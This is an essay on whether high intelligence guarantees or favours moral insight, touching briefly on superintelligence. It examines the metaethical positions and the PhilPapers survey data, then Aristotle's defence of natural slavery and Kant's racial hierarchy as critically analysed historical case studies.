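# Can great intelligence coexist with moral error?

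## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Intelligence is the general ability to learn, reason and solve problems. Moral insight is the ability to judge reliably what is right, wrong, good or bad. Whether intelligence brings moral insight is an old question in ethics. It also matters to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true and how anyone could know. History gives reason to doubt that it does, because some people who could reason well made moral errors. *Responding to Morally Flawed Historical Philosophers and Philosophies*, by Abundez-Guerra and Nobis, lists examples among philosophers. Aristotle thought some people were slaves "by nature", Hume and Kant were racists, Mill condoned colonialism, the logician Gottlob Frege was an anti-Semite and Martin Heidegger was a Nazi.

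### Three statements and a missing fourth

The difficulty comes from holding three statements together:

1. There are moral facts.
2. Capable reasoners can discover them.
3. Some of the most capable reasoners on record got grave moral matters wrong.

Many people feel that the record of clever men defending slavery or racial hierarchy embarrasses the whole idea of discoverable moral facts. But the three statements are consistent, because people who can discover something may still fail to. Able chemists of the eighteenth century believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. There were facts about combustion all the same, and chemists later found them. To get a contradiction one has to add a premise:

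4. Anyone with enough ability will discover the moral facts.

If the people in statement 3 had enough ability, then by statement 4 they would have got these matters right, and they did not. At least one of the statements must be given up, and statement 4 is the easiest to give up because moral realism, the belief in objective moral facts, does not include it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* points out that if objective facts do not depend on our mental activity, they are exactly the facts that everyone could be mistaken about. A realist who also wants guaranteed access to these facts needs a separate argument for it, and the facts' independence from our minds makes that access harder to defend.

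Giving up statement 1 does not save statement 4, because if there are no moral facts, no amount of ability will discover any. So the cases can count against the claim that ability is enough to discover moral facts without settling whether such facts exist. Statement 2 could also be the false one. A person can consistently believe that there are objective moral facts and that nobody has good grounds for any belief about them.

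### The guarantee claim and the tendency claim

The added premise amounts to the guarantee claim, that sufficient intelligence ensures moral insight. A weaker and more plausible claim is the tendency claim, that intelligence makes moral insight more likely, other things being equal.

Both claims appear in recent writing on superintelligence, an imagined machine intellect far beyond any human one. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, discusses an argument by Müller and Cannon that skill in moral reasoning is tied to skill in other reasoning, so a mind that reasons better than humans about everything else should also reason better about morality. Peter Railton argues more cautiously that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, citing cognitive deficits in psychopaths among other evidence. As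 Dung reads him, Railton allows that a superintelligence could lack moral abilities and makes only a tendency claim, though a strong one, that the abilities would develop together by default.

Different evidence bears on each claim. One clear case of a sufficiently intelligent person without moral insight refutes the guarantee. A defender of the guarantee can reply that Aristotle was not intelligent enough. That reply is logically possible, but if the threshold is above Aristotle's level of intelligence, the guarantee covers hardly anyone who has ever lived and gives no reason to trust the moral judgement of clever human beings.

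No number of famous intelligent people who made moral errors would refute the tendency claim, just as a few smokers who live to ninety do not refute the link between smoking and early death. Testing the claim requires comparing how often more and less intelligent people err when they have the same upbringing, information and interests. The cases of Aristotle and Kant do not provide that comparison, because they attract attention for being both brilliant and wrong, while most of their less intelligent contemporaries who held the same opinions left no books.

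Some authors use "intelligence" more narrowly. Nick Bostrom, whose work on superintelligence Dung defends, uses it to mean skill at reaching one's goals, whatever they are. Such skill doesn't limit which goals one has, but it might still bring knowledge of which goals one *ought* to have. So even in Bostrom's sense, whether intelligence brings moral insight remains an open question, separate from whether it limits one's goals.

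### Judging wrongly, acting badly, not caring

A moral error is a mistaken moral judgement, such as Aristotle's conclusion that slavery was just for some people. Clever people can also go wrong morally without any failure of insight. Some judge correctly but fail to act on their judgement, out of fear, appetite or laziness. Others do not care about morality at all, even though they may know what it requires.

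Discussions of flawed thinkers tend not to separate mistaken moral opinions from bad conduct. The list in Abundez-Guerra and Nobis includes both the opinions of Aristotle and Kant and the conduct of Rousseau, who abandoned his children, and Wittgenstein, who beat his young students. Rousseau's conduct counts against the guarantee claim only if he thought it was right to abandon his children. If he thought it was wrong and did it anyway, the fault was not in his moral insight.

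Philosophers call a person who does not care about morality an amoralist. Dung imagines a professor of moral philosophy who has an excellent theoretical grasp of the subject but feels no motivation to behave morally. Whether this professor makes real moral judgements depends on motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Internalists can allow for weakness of will, because the motivation need not win. But they cannot allow sincere judgement with no motivation at all, so they say that the professor is using moral words without meaning them, or lacks the concepts. Externalists reject internalism and can accept that the professor's judgements are sincere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) reports the reply that a person might be so depressed, so weak-willed or so evil that she stays unmoved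 by what she sincerely thinks valuable. Philosophers were almost evenly split in a 2020 poll of the profession, reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, in which 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 39% towards externalism.

These failures can look alike to a historian. A man who served a murderous regime may have believed in it, may have despised it but wanted the salary, or may never have given the matter much thought. Only the first case is a clear example of moral error, and historians usually need his writings, his private remarks or his reasoning under pressure to tell which case it was.

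### What "slavery is wrong" might mean

Philosophers give very different accounts of what moral claims are, even simple ones such as "slavery is wrong", and the kind of mistake a moral error is depends on the account.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. A realist who accepts that slavery is wrong holds that this is a fact, and that it would still be a fact if every human being came to approve of slavery. Moral anti-realism is the denial of this view, and it takes several forms.

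Error theorists agree with realists that the sentence is meant to state an objective fact. But they think all such claims are untrue, because nothing in the world has the property of being wrong. An atheist takes much the same view of "God loves you", treating it as a real assertion that is untrue.

Expressivists deny that the sentence is a description. They think someone who utters it expresses an attitude, such as disapproval of slavery or a plan to have no part in it. In A. J. Ayer's early, blunt version, "stealing money is wrong" expresses the same thing as "Stealing money!!" said in a tone of disapproval. Simon Blackburn and others have since tried to show that an expressivist can still legitimately say it is *true* that stealing is wrong.

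Relativists hold that the sentence is true or false only relative to a person's or group's standards. It may be true by the standards of a modern democracy and false by those of an ancient slaveholding city.

Constructivists think moral truths follow from what an agent who values things is already committed to. To them, "slavery is wrong" is true if anyone who values anything, and thinks through what that involves, must reject slavery. If agents start from different commitments, different moral claims may be true for them, which would bring constructivism closer to relativism.

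These views can overlap. Someone could believe that the universe objectively assigns different duties to different castes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism would count that person as both a relativist and a realist. Relativism conflicts with realism only when the standards come from what people think or feel. Constructivism is even harder to classify. The encyclopedia's entry on realism requires only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true, and many constructivists can meet that condition. They don't count as realists if the definition also requires the facts to hold independently of anyone's attitudes.

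Specialists remain divided over moral realism. According to Dung, 65.35% of metaethicists in 2020 accepted or leaned towards realism, 25.88% towards anti-realism, and 11.40% gave some other answer. Among all the philosophers who answered, PhilPapers recorded 62% for realism and 26% against. A more specific question divided realists into naturalists, who hold that moral facts belong to the natural world that science studies, and non-naturalists, who deny this. The online commentary *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports how 68 metaethicists, all from departments comparable to those in the survey's 2009 edition, answered that question.

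| View | All respondents (1,024) | Metaethicists (68) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalism | 27% | 37% |
| Naturalist realism | 32% | 29% |
| Constructivism | 21% | 18% |
| Expressivism | 11% | 13% |
| Error theory | 5% | 7% |

Respondents could choose more than one view, and some chose none of these, so the columns need not add up to 100. The question had no option for relativism. The broader question offered only the labels "moral realism" and "moral anti-realism", so constructivists had to decide for themselves where they belonged. Only 23% of the invited philosophers completed the survey. A majority of this size does not settle whether moral realism is true. If the realists are right, about a quarter of the people who study the subject for a living are wrong about it, and if the anti-realists are right, the proportion is nearer two thirds.

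### What makes it fair to speak of error

Experts are deeply divided over whether there are objective moral facts, so calling Aristotle's view of slavery an error can seem presumptuous. J. L. Mackie's distinction between first-order and second-order moral views helps here. In the extract in LibreTexts' *JL Mackie*, a first-order view takes a practical stand, such as that slavery is wrong, while a second-order view concerns the status of moral values, "where and how they fit into the world". Mackie thought the two were completely independent, so a person could deny that there are objective values and still hold strong moral opinions.

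Nearly everyone in the debate, including anti-realists, rejects slavery and genocide. An expressivist will say that murdering innocent children for fun is wrong, and mean it. An error theorist who denies that torture has the property of wrongness does not conclude that torture is permissible, because moral permissibility would be another property that nothing has. Realists and anti-realists disagree about what their shared rejection amounts to. In a passage reproduced on the quotation page *J. L. Mackie*, Mackie allows that people might go on valuing and condemning things in just the same way whether or not objective values exist, but he holds that something "backs up and validates" part of that concern only if such values exist. Calling a defence of slavery a moral error means taking a first-order moral position, which anti-realists can do as well as realists.

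Not everyone will accept that the two levels can be separated so cleanly. Lecture notes from Pomona College introduce Mackie's claim with the question "Do we buy it?", and there is reason to hesitate. For an error theorist, "slavery is wrong" and "slavery is just" are both untrue, so it is hard to see how Aristotle's opinion can be *mistaken* in a way that its opposite is not. The error theorist can oppose slavery as fiercely as anyone, but cannot complain that Aristotle missed a moral truth that others found.

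Being wrong is also different from being blameworthy. Abundez-Guerra and Nobis consider the defense that past thinkers did not know any better, given the standards of their times. That may excuse them, but it concedes that their views were wrong, since it would make no sense to excuse someone for being right.

### Why the cases begin with Aristotle

Moral conclusions usually depend on ordinary facts. Suppose a man believes that certain people cannot run their own lives, and concludes that they are better off with a master. His belief about their abilities is a non-moral mistake, meaning a false belief about ordinary facts, or an error in logic, on which a moral conclusion rests. Correcting it may overturn the conclusion too. Abundez-Guerra and Nobis ask of flawed thinkers in general whether better information would have given them a better philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia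 of Philosophy entry on realism, some realists think that in most moral disagreements people share basic principles but disagree about the facts. Other realists think that some disagreements are fundamentally moral, and attribute many of these to the distorting effects of emotion and self-interest.

If every grave error by a brilliant person went back to bad information, a defender of the guarantee claim could amend it to say that intelligence *together with the facts* ensures moral insight. Testing the amended claim requires cases in which factual error explains less and less. Aristotle comes first because his defence of slavery relies so heavily on a false picture of other people's minds. Factual error explains progressively less in the cases of Kant, the educated Nazis and the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued for preventive nuclear war. Studies of high scorers and of ethics professors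 then provide comparisons that single lives cannot. The final cases are minds that philosophers have invented for the purpose, with no false non-moral beliefs and no inconsistency among their values.

Evidence gets cleaner along this scale, but also less real. We can suspect that any historical figure's moral error rested on a further factual mistake, and nobody can rerun his life with that mistake removed. Pointing out a contradiction might not have helped either, since a thinker who sees that two of his opinions conflict may keep the worse one. The inventor of an imaginary mind can stipulate that it has no hidden factual mistakes, but because it is invented, it can show only what is conceivable, not what any actual reasoner would come to believe.

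## Aristotle's defence of slavery

Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature and that slavery is good for them. He wrote in the fourth century BC, when slaves did much of the work in Athens, which gave its citizens time for politics and study. The argument is a sketch of a few pages in the first book, mostly in chapters 3 to 7 (cited as I.3 to I.7), with an important addition in chapter 13. Heath (2008) points out in *Aristotle on natural slavery* that Aristotle's main subject in these chapters is the difference between kinds of authority, and that he discusses slavery as one of them, leaving gaps and apparent inconsistencies.

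### The argument step by step

In I.4 Aristotle calls the slave a living tool and defines a natural slave as someone who by nature belongs to another person. In I.5 he asks whether there are any such people and sees "no difficulty" in answering yes. He points to pairs in which one side naturally rules the other, such as soul and body or humans and tame animals. He thinks that where people differ as much as that, the lower sort are better off under a master. In his view, a natural slave can follow reasoning but does not have it himself. In I.13 Aristotle says more bluntly that the slave "has no deliberative faculty at all".

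In *Aristotle's Defense of Slavery*, Lowe sets this out as premises and conclusions. The version below separates the claim that it is just to own such people from the claim that they benefit from direction.

| Step | Claim | Passage | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some people by nature cannot deliberate for themselves. | I.5, I.13 | Factual |
| 2 | Such people are better off under the direction of someone who can. | I.5 | Partly factual, partly moral |
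| 3 | It is just to own people who are better off under such direction. | I.4–I.6 | Moral |
| 4 | So slavery is just and beneficial for some people. | I.5 | Conclusion from 1–3 |
| 5 | Non-Greeks, who make up most of the slaves in Athens, are generally people of this kind. | I.2, I.6 | Factual |
| 6 | So most slavery in Athens is just. | Implied | Conclusion from 4 and 5 |

Step 2 is mixed because "better off" depends on what makes a life good. Aristotle thought that the best life consists of virtuous activity, and that a natural slave cannot achieve this alone. Heath compares the master to a pair of glasses, because the master supplies the guidance that the slave lacks. On this view, the slave shares in a worthwhile life by helping the master to live one.

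In his ethical works, however, Aristotle denies that master and slave have anything in common, and says that only the user of a tool benefits from it. Lockwood (2007), in *Is Natural Slavery Beneficial?*, tries to reconcile the two accounts. He suggests that two separate people can have a *common* benefit, while a part and its whole have the *same* benefit. In I.6, Aristotle calls the slave a part of his master. Lockwood himself sees problems in applying this to two human beings. Greek and Roman owners could lawfully beat their slaves or work them to death (Wilson, *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?*), and a master could prosper while his slave died in a mine.

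### What natural slaves were supposed to lack

Aristotle had evidence that foreigners could reason. He credited the Egyptians with inventing mathematics, thought the Babylonians good astronomers, and knew that the Persian king Xerxes had organised an invasion of Greece. Heath therefore argues that the defect Aristotle saw in natural slaves was narrower than a complete inability to reason. A natural slave could design a pot or plan a campaign, and could have ideas of right and wrong, but he could not fit his separate aims together into a life that was good as a whole. Someone who wants to feed a hungry stranger, for instance, must also notice that the food at hand belongs to somebody else. Heath compares the defect to his own trouble recognising rotated shapes. He cannot work out the answer, but he sees why it is right when someone shows him.

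Aristotle seems to have blamed climate for what he saw as non-Greeks' poor practical deliberation. In Book VII of the Politics, he writes that cold makes Europeans spirited but less intelligent, that Asians are intelligent but lack spirit, and that Greeks, living in between, have both. On Heath's reconstruction, too much or too little spirit disrupts practical deliberation. On this reading, too much spirit also makes Europeans impulsive and so poor at technical and theoretical thinking, while Asians, who have too little, remain good at both.

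El Nabolsy (2019), in *Aristotle on Natural Slavery*, rejects the narrow reading. In I.2 Aristotle makes foresight the mark of a natural master and does not restrict it to ethical matters, so El Nabolsy takes him to deny natural slaves high-level thinking in general. If El Nabolsy is right, Aristotle's factual mistake was worse, because Aristotle had himself recorded facts that contradicted this broad claim. The narrow claim was also false, but it was much harder to disprove, since foreigners' invasions and inventions would not show that they could organise their lives around a sound idea of the good.

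### What remains once the facts are right

Correcting steps 1 and 5 removes the case for slavery as Athenians practised it. If foreigners can deliberate as well as Greeks, step 6 fails. If no one, or hardly anyone, fits the description of a natural slave, step 4 justifies almost no slavery. Aristotle also thought it unjust to enslave people who were not natural slaves, so his own theory, combined with the right facts, implies that nearly all the slavery around him was unjust. This supports the amended guarantee claim, that intelligence together with the facts ensures moral insight.

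The correction does not remove step 3, the claim that those who cannot deliberate may be owned. Some people cannot deliberate, such as those with severe brain damage or advanced dementia. Lowe observes that they would benefit from competent guardians, "not a lifetime of forced labor". Heath says that even if people fitting Aristotle's description existed, it would not be just to enslave them. Someone could agree with Aristotle about every detail of these people's abilities and still reject his conclusion. Step 3 is therefore a moral error, separate from any mistake about people's abilities.

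A defender of the amended claim might call it a slip in logic instead. El Nabolsy reports such an argument by the scholar Nicholas D. Smith. Aristotle says that the soul rules the body as a master rules a slave, but that reason rules desire as a king or statesman rules. Desire resembles the natural slave, because both can listen to reason without having it. By Aristotle's own analogy, then, natural slaves should have a king rather than an owner. His treatment of children supports the same conclusion. He holds that because a child's power of deliberation is immature, a father should rule his children like a king, out of love.

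But Aristotle could have removed this inconsistency without giving up slavery. According to Heath, Aristotle held that slavery exists for the master's sake and benefits the slave only incidentally. He could have said that this is why a master may use a slave in ways that a father may not use a child. Logic alone could not have shown him what was wrong with that, because he would also have had to see that the slave's good matters as much as the master's.

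Callard (2020), in *Should We Cancel Aristotle?*, traces Aristotle's defence of slavery to his idea of human worth. He thought people acquire their worth by becoming virtuous, so those who cannot or do not become virtuous have no grounds for demanding equal respect. She finds no notion of intrinsic human dignity in his thought. Aristotle recognised a few claims that slaves have as human beings. Heath notes that Aristotle thought it wrong to hunt people for food or sacrifice, and that on his principles a master who promised a slave freedom for good service would act unjustly by breaking his word. But Aristotle did not think that being human gave anyone a right to be free.

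### The evidence Aristotle had

Much of what we know about ancient opposition to slavery comes from Aristotle. In I.3 he mentions people who hold that slavery is contrary to nature, exists only by law, and is therefore unjust. In I.6 he says that many jurists attack the rule that prisoners of war belong to the victors, because they "detest the notion" that superior strength entitles one man to enslave another. Philobiblon's *A moral test* reproduces an ancient line that the philosopher Bernard Williams quoted, "no one was ever born a slave by nature".

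Aristotle conceded to his opponents that a war might be unjust and that even men of the highest rank might be captured and sold, so captivity did not prove that someone was a natural slave. He also admitted that nature often fails to give slaves and free men different bodies, and that good parents do not always have good children. A buyer in the slave market could therefore judge whether a man was a natural slave only by whether he was foreign.

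That was a poor guide, even by Aristotle's own account. El Nabolsy points out that he discusses the constitution of Carthage, sometimes favourably, and classes the Persian ruler Cyrus as a king, meaning one who rules for the common good. Slaves in Athens did not fit the theory either. According to Lowe, some worked as bankers and accountants. In I.7 Aristotle writes that masters who can afford it leave their households to a steward while they do philosophy or politics, and Heath notes that the steward was a slave.

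Aristotle's proposal to reward slaves with freedom is also hard to reconcile with his theory. In Book VII he recommends that masters offer this reward to all slaves, and in his will he told his heirs not to sell the slaves who had looked after him, and to free them at a suitable age if they deserved it. If natural slaves are better off with a master, freedom should harm them. El Nabolsy adds that the offer should not tempt Asians if, as Aristotle says elsewhere, they put up with despotic rule without complaint.

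Heath answers the first difficulty by arguing that slavery exists for the master's benefit, so the master need not keep a slave for the slave's own good. The prospect of freedom makes the slave work better, and a shorter period of keen service might give the slave a more worthwhile life than a longer, reluctant one. This makes the proposal consistent, but it still relies on slaves who want to run their own lives and will work towards that goal for years. A master who saw his slaves do this had good reason to doubt that they were unable to direct their lives.

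So some Greeks did detect the error. But El Nabolsy notes that no known ancient thinker called for abolition, even among those who thought slavery unjust, and wide agreement that it was wrong came only many centuries later.

### Whether Aristotle meant it

Some scholars deny that Aristotle held the view usually attributed to him. Steven B. Smith, a political scientist at Yale, argues in Public Seminar that Aristotle was quietly undermining slavery. Aristotle presents the subject as a debate and keeps raising doubts about how anyone could identify a natural slave. He had reason to be careful, since he was a foreigner in the city that had executed Socrates. Lockwood mentions two other scholars, Ambler and Nichols, who read the contradictions in the text as deliberate hints of a hidden critique.

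If they are right, Aristotle is not an example of a brilliant person who made a grave moral error. But an author afraid of seeming subversive could have left slavery alone, or described it without calling it "both expedient and right". Smith also says that Aristotle disputes the idea that slavery suits only non-Greeks. In I.6 Aristotle does say that Greeks who apply the word "slave" only to foreigners really mean natural slaves. In I.2, though, he describes foreigners as "a community of slaves", and in Book VII he wants slaves or subject foreigners to farm the land of his ideal city. The doubts that Smith finds are real, but Aristotle had to set them aside to plan his city this way.

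### Why a good reasoner defended slavery

One explanation for Aristotle's defence of slavery is self-interest. He owned slaves, and El Nabolsy argues that Aristotle's political theory also needed them. Citizens of his ideal city must have leisure to develop virtue and take part in politics, so other people must do the manual work. For the city to be just, there must be many people whom it is just to enslave. Modern estimates of the slave population of Athens range from 15% to 40% of the total. If Aristotle had decided that natural slaves were a rare accident of birth, his city would not have had enough of them. El Nabolsy grants that this does not prove bias, because every political theorist needs some convenient facts to be true. His stronger evidence is that Aristotle kept his view of foreigners despite what he knew about Carthage and Persia.

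This would be a case of motivated reasoning, in which people steer their reasoning, often without noticing, towards a conclusion that they want or their group holds. Heath thinks it too easy to dismiss the theory as ideology. He prefers to explain its appeal by confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and by the habit of attributing people's behaviour to their character when their situation is responsible. He cites an experiment in which people's places in a hierarchy affected how participants judged their traits, even though the participants knew the places had been assigned at random. The two explanations are compatible, since ordinary biases could have made the theory look plausible to Aristotle, and his interests would have discouraged him from checking it.

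Another explanation is custom, since Lowe concludes that even brilliant philosophers can accept their society's practices uncritically. This describes Aristotle's factual beliefs better than his philosophical work, because he took up the criticisms of slavery and tried to answer them. Custom may have misled him by shaping the evidence he saw. Lowe suggests that slaves without education, forced to labour all their lives, probably did lack some of the intellectual abilities of free citizens, and that Aristotle mistook an effect of slavery for a fact about their nature.

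In *Shame and Necessity*, Bernard Williams denied that Aristotle's view of slavery was the customary one. According to Gisela Striker's review in the London Review of Books, Williams thought that most Greeks regarded slavery as necessary rather than just. They saw enslavement as a terrible misfortune, but could not imagine keeping their way of life without slavery, so they seldom asked whether it was just. Aristotle also thought slavery necessary, and remarks in I.4 that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. But he did ask whether it was just, and he wrongly tried to justify it. Williams wrote, in a passage that Lockwood quotes, that "if there is something worse than accepting slavery, it consists in defending it."

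On this account, Aristotle's intelligence helped to produce his error. An Athenian who was indifferent to slavery had no theory that it was just. Aristotle wanted his beliefs to be consistent, and since he would not give up slavery, he adopted a false view of slaves. If this happened often, it would also be a problem for the tendency claim, because the urge to justify their own conduct would lead some clever people who had been indifferent to a wrong to believe it was right.

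Williams's contrast may be too neat. A 1993 review in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review criticises him for treating "the Greeks" as if they all held the same views and for reading Aristotle without sympathy. El Nabolsy cites the historian Paul Cartledge for the view that by Aristotle's time most Greeks already believed foreigners to be inferior, so Aristotle's main factual premise was probably conventional even if his theory was not. Striker adds, in Aristotle's favour, that by tying the justice of slavery to the lack of reason, he made explicit why it is wrong to enslave people who can reason and decide for themselves. This was a good standard for judging the slavery around him, but he misapplied it.

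### Whether he could have known better

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams doubts that past societies made people unable to see such wrongs. She thinks that much moral ignorance is "affected", meaning that people choose to remain ignorant because the truth would be inconvenient. Benson's *Culture and Responsibility* quotes her description of this as "a choice not to know something that is morally important" and that would otherwise be easy to know. Free Greeks profited from slavery, so they had good reason not to look into it. In her view, they were to blame for their ignorance.

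Benson replies that Aristotle did examine the objections to slavery, despite having the same incentives as other free men to leave the question alone, and still reached the wrong answer. Benson thinks it at least as likely that Aristotle was unable to see the truth as that he clung to a falsehood to protect his privileges. Evidence against slavery was hard to see because slavery prevented the people it oppressed from showing what they could do, and an aristocrat would have had little personal contact with them. The point about contact is weak in Aristotle's case, since his will mentions slaves who had taken care of him. Benson's argument works better for someone born into slavery and brought up to think of himself as another man's equipment. Such a person might not conceive of slavery as a human arrangement that people could question.

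*Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* (2017) takes an intermediate position, arguing that people can be to blame for ignorance that their whole culture shares, usually without having knowingly done wrong to bring it about. Aristotle's ignorance could be culpable in this way if arrogance, say, made him too ready to believe that foreigners were inferior, even if he never deliberately ignored evidence to the contrary.

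The guarantee claim fails whether Moody-Adams or Benson is right about blame. On Moody-Adams's account, Aristotle could have discovered the truth but did not want to, while on Benson's, he may have tried, but his place in society kept the evidence from him. Only Benson's account is compatible with the amended claim, because it traces Aristotle's error to missing evidence. Yet better evidence about slaves' abilities would still not have shown him that it is wrong to own people who really cannot deliberate.

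## Kant's racial hierarchy and his universal moral law

Unlike Aristotle, Immanuel Kant had a moral principle that forbade owning people, and he published it in the same decade in which he ranked the human races and described two of them as fit only for slavery. His *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) contains the formula of humanity, which requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". We use other people as means all the time, for instance when we buy bread from a baker. The formula forbids using them *merely* as means, as if their own purposes did not count, and slavery seems to be a clear violation of it.

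### What Kant wrote about race

In *Kant and Slavery* (2022), the philosopher Huaping Lu-Adler quotes a passage from Kant's early book *Observations on the Feeling of the Beautiful and Sublime* (1764), in which Kant calls a Black carpenter's colour "a distinct proof that what he said was stupid". Kant also repeats David Hume's claim in *Observations* that no Black person had ever shown any talent, and concludes that Black and white people differ as much in mental powers as in colour.

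Kant later wrote three essays on race, in 1775 (revised in 1777), 1785 and 1788. He argued that all human beings descend from common ancestors, who had the potential to develop into any of the races. In his account, people who settled in different climates developed different traits, which their descendants kept wherever they moved. This theory does not by itself imply a ranking, and Kant gives none in the 1785 essay. But he does rank the races in the 1788 essay, as Pauline Kleingeld shows in *Kant's Second Thoughts on Race* (2007). He calls Native Americans "incapable of any culture" and places them at the bottom, with Black people just above them. He also cites with approval James Tobin, a merchant who opposed abolition and claimed that freed slaves in America and England never settled down to proper work. In the same year Kant published the *Critique of Practical Reason*, his second major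 work on ethics.

Kant also taught these views. Emmanuel Eze, whose 1995 essay opened the modern debate about Kant and race, stressed that Kant lectured on anthropology and geography for forty years. Kleingeld's *Anti-Racism and Kant Scholarship* (2024) collects many of the relevant passages. In notes for his anthropology lectures from the 1780s, Kant wrote that Native Americans and Black people "cannot govern themselves" and so "serve only as slaves". He thought that Indians could be good pupils but could not handle abstract concepts. He credited only whites, among whom he included Arabs, Turks and Persians, with "all incentives and talents". In geography lectures he told students which African peoples made the most desirable slaves. As late as 1792 he reportedly said of labour on the Caribbean sugar plantations that "only Negroes were created for it". Many of these remarks survive only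 in students' notes, which may not preserve his exact words, but the same ranking appears in his own handwriting and in print.

### The critics Kant answered

Several of Kant's contemporaries objected. His former student Johann Gottfried Herder argued that nobody could draw clear boundaries between races, and gave evidence of the culture, strength and liveliness of Native Americans. In a 1785 review of Herder's book, Kant remarked that the concept of race must not yet be precise enough for Herder. At about the same time he wrote his second essay, which defined race more precisely. It dealt only with physical differences, so it did not address Herder's evidence about Native Americans. Three years later Kant again described them as weak and indifferent.

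Johann Daniel Metzger, a professor of medicine at Kant's university, attacked the theory on physiological grounds. He thought that accidental causes could produce new heritable traits at any time, so no racial feature was permanent. But Metzger, unlike Herder, considered white people superior, which shows that people could reject Kant's biology and still keep his hierarchy.

The most prominent critic was Georg Forster, who had sailed around the world with Captain Cook and knew many non-Europeans personally. In a 1786 essay he accused Kant of forcing the facts to fit a theory. According to Kant's theory, all human beings were related, and Forster asked whether the thought that Black people are our brothers had ever "caused the raised whip of the slave driver to be lowered".

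Kant replied to Forster in his 1788 essay. According to Kleingeld, he clarified his philosophical method but did not address the many empirical difficulties Forster had raised, and Lu-Adler says he sidestepped the question about the whip. Forster had asked why a wisely designed Nature would prevent later migrants from adapting to a new climate. Kant answered that Nature wanted to discourage people from moving from hot countries to cold ones. As evidence he claimed, citing Tobin, that Black and Indian people who had ended up in the north never became settled farmers or manual workers.

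Tobin was attacking a book by the abolitionist James Ramsay, and Lu-Adler notes that the German volume in which Kant read Tobin also contained an abridged translation of Ramsay. Kant therefore had access to both sides of the dispute and endorsed Tobin, the defender of slavery. A year earlier, in 1787, Quobna Ottobah Cugoano, a formerly enslaved African living in Britain, had published a detailed rebuttal of Tobin's arguments.

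Missing information explains less of Kant's error than of Aristotle's. Kant relied on travellers' reports, many of them bad, but he also had reports that contradicted his view, from critics he took seriously enough to answer. *Kant's Race Theory, Forster's Counter, and the Metaphysics of Color* argues that he developed his account of purpose in nature, which is some of his most original philosophical work, partly to protect his theory of race from criticism like Forster's.

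### A sound principle, badly applied

Many Kant scholars think that the formula of humanity covers everyone and that Kant failed to apply it. Robert Louden, for example, writes that Kant's theory is "stronger than his prejudices". Kleingeld, who calls the Kant of the 1780s an "inconsistent universalist", supports this reading from his texts. In the *Groundwork*, Kant writes that a human being, like every rational being, exists as an end in itself. In the essays on race, he insists that all races belong to one human species. It follows that people of every race are ends in themselves, so Kant contradicted himself when he accepted slavery.

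If she is right, Kant's false beliefs about other races cannot fully explain his acceptance of slavery. Aristotle's principle permitted owning people who cannot deliberate, but Kant's contains no such exception. Even if white people had been more talented than everyone else, as he believed, the formula would still have protected the less talented, because it applies to human beings as rational beings, regardless of how gifted they are. Kant must therefore have made a further mistake. Either he did not notice what his principle implied, or he assumed a restriction on it that he never stated.

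Kleingeld argues that Kant's racism also influenced which problems he thought worth discussing, so readers cannot simply delete the racist remarks and keep the rest. His political philosophy of the 1780s dealt with relations between states but had no category of rights to protect people in Africa or America from European powers. Someone who believed that these people needed European masters would have seen no reason to add one.

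### Mills and the people who did not count

The philosopher Charles Mills rejected this picture. In *Black Rights White Wrongs*, he argues that by "persons" Kant meant, on this planet, white people, and more exactly white men, and that everyone else was a "sub-person", a human being with lower moral status. On this reading, Kant never intended the principle of respect for persons to cover everyone, so he did not misapply it.

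Mills's evidence includes Kant's remarks about natural slaves and his failure to condemn African slavery even when the subject came up. Mills also cites Kant's description of women as "passive citizens" with no right to political participation. Kant could therefore use universal language while giving half of humanity a lesser standing. Mills, following Eze, answers those who consider the writings on race peripheral by pointing out that Kant gave 72 courses on anthropology and geography and only 28 on moral philosophy.

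Mills's main argument, however, is that charity requires us to interpret an author as consistent where we can, and that believing in both equal persons and natural slaves would be a "flagrant" contradiction. In a passage that Lu-Adler quotes, he says that anyone "of the most minimal intelligence" would have noticed it, let alone one of the smartest minds. But this assumes that a very intelligent person would not miss a glaring moral inconsistency, which is part of what Kant's case is supposed to test. That assumption also fits badly with another argument in the same book, where Mills observes that Robert Nozick's theory of justice requires the rectification of past thefts, but that philosophers discussing Nozick have hardly ever mentioned reparations for Black and Native Americans. He concludes that logic does little to determine what people actually think about, and this may be true of Kant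 too.

Kleingeld's textual objection to Mills is that Kant regarded all races as human. Mills replied that "human" can mean a member of the biological species or a being with full moral standing, and that Kant granted all races only the first. In *Race, Culture, and the Horizons of Agency*, McNulty (2025) gives the most detailed recent defence of this reply. McNulty starts from Kant's statement that humanity, in the moral sense, is the capacity to set oneself ends. Kant used "culture" to mean the developed ability to achieve whatever ends one sets. He said that Native Americans had no culture and that Black people had only the culture of servants, which McNulty takes to mean skill at carrying out a master's purposes. McNulty concludes that in Kant's eyes neither group could set its own ends, and so neither had the humanity that the formula requires us to respect.

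The last step is the weak one. McNulty himself says that the ability to set ends is a precondition of culture, so a person could have that ability and still lack culture. He therefore needs his other evidence, such as Kant's claims that these peoples lacked drive and could not lead themselves. Lucy Allais, one of the critics he answers, thinks that people can be lazy and govern themselves poorly while still acting for reasons. Tobin's story supports Allais. He complained that freed people gave up the crafts they had been forced to practise and became pedlars, innkeepers, hunters and fishermen. Kant cited the story to show a lack of drive, but it would be odd evidence that these people had no ends of their own, since they were choosing what to do with their lives.

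Lu-Adler's 2023 book *Kant, Race, and Racism* gives a different argument for consistency. As Kleingeld reports it, Kant's moral theory is about purely rational beings and his geography is about embodied ones, so the two are "perfectly consistent". Kleingeld replies that purely rational beings would do right automatically and need no commands. The *Groundwork* addresses actual human beings, whose desires tempt them to do wrong.

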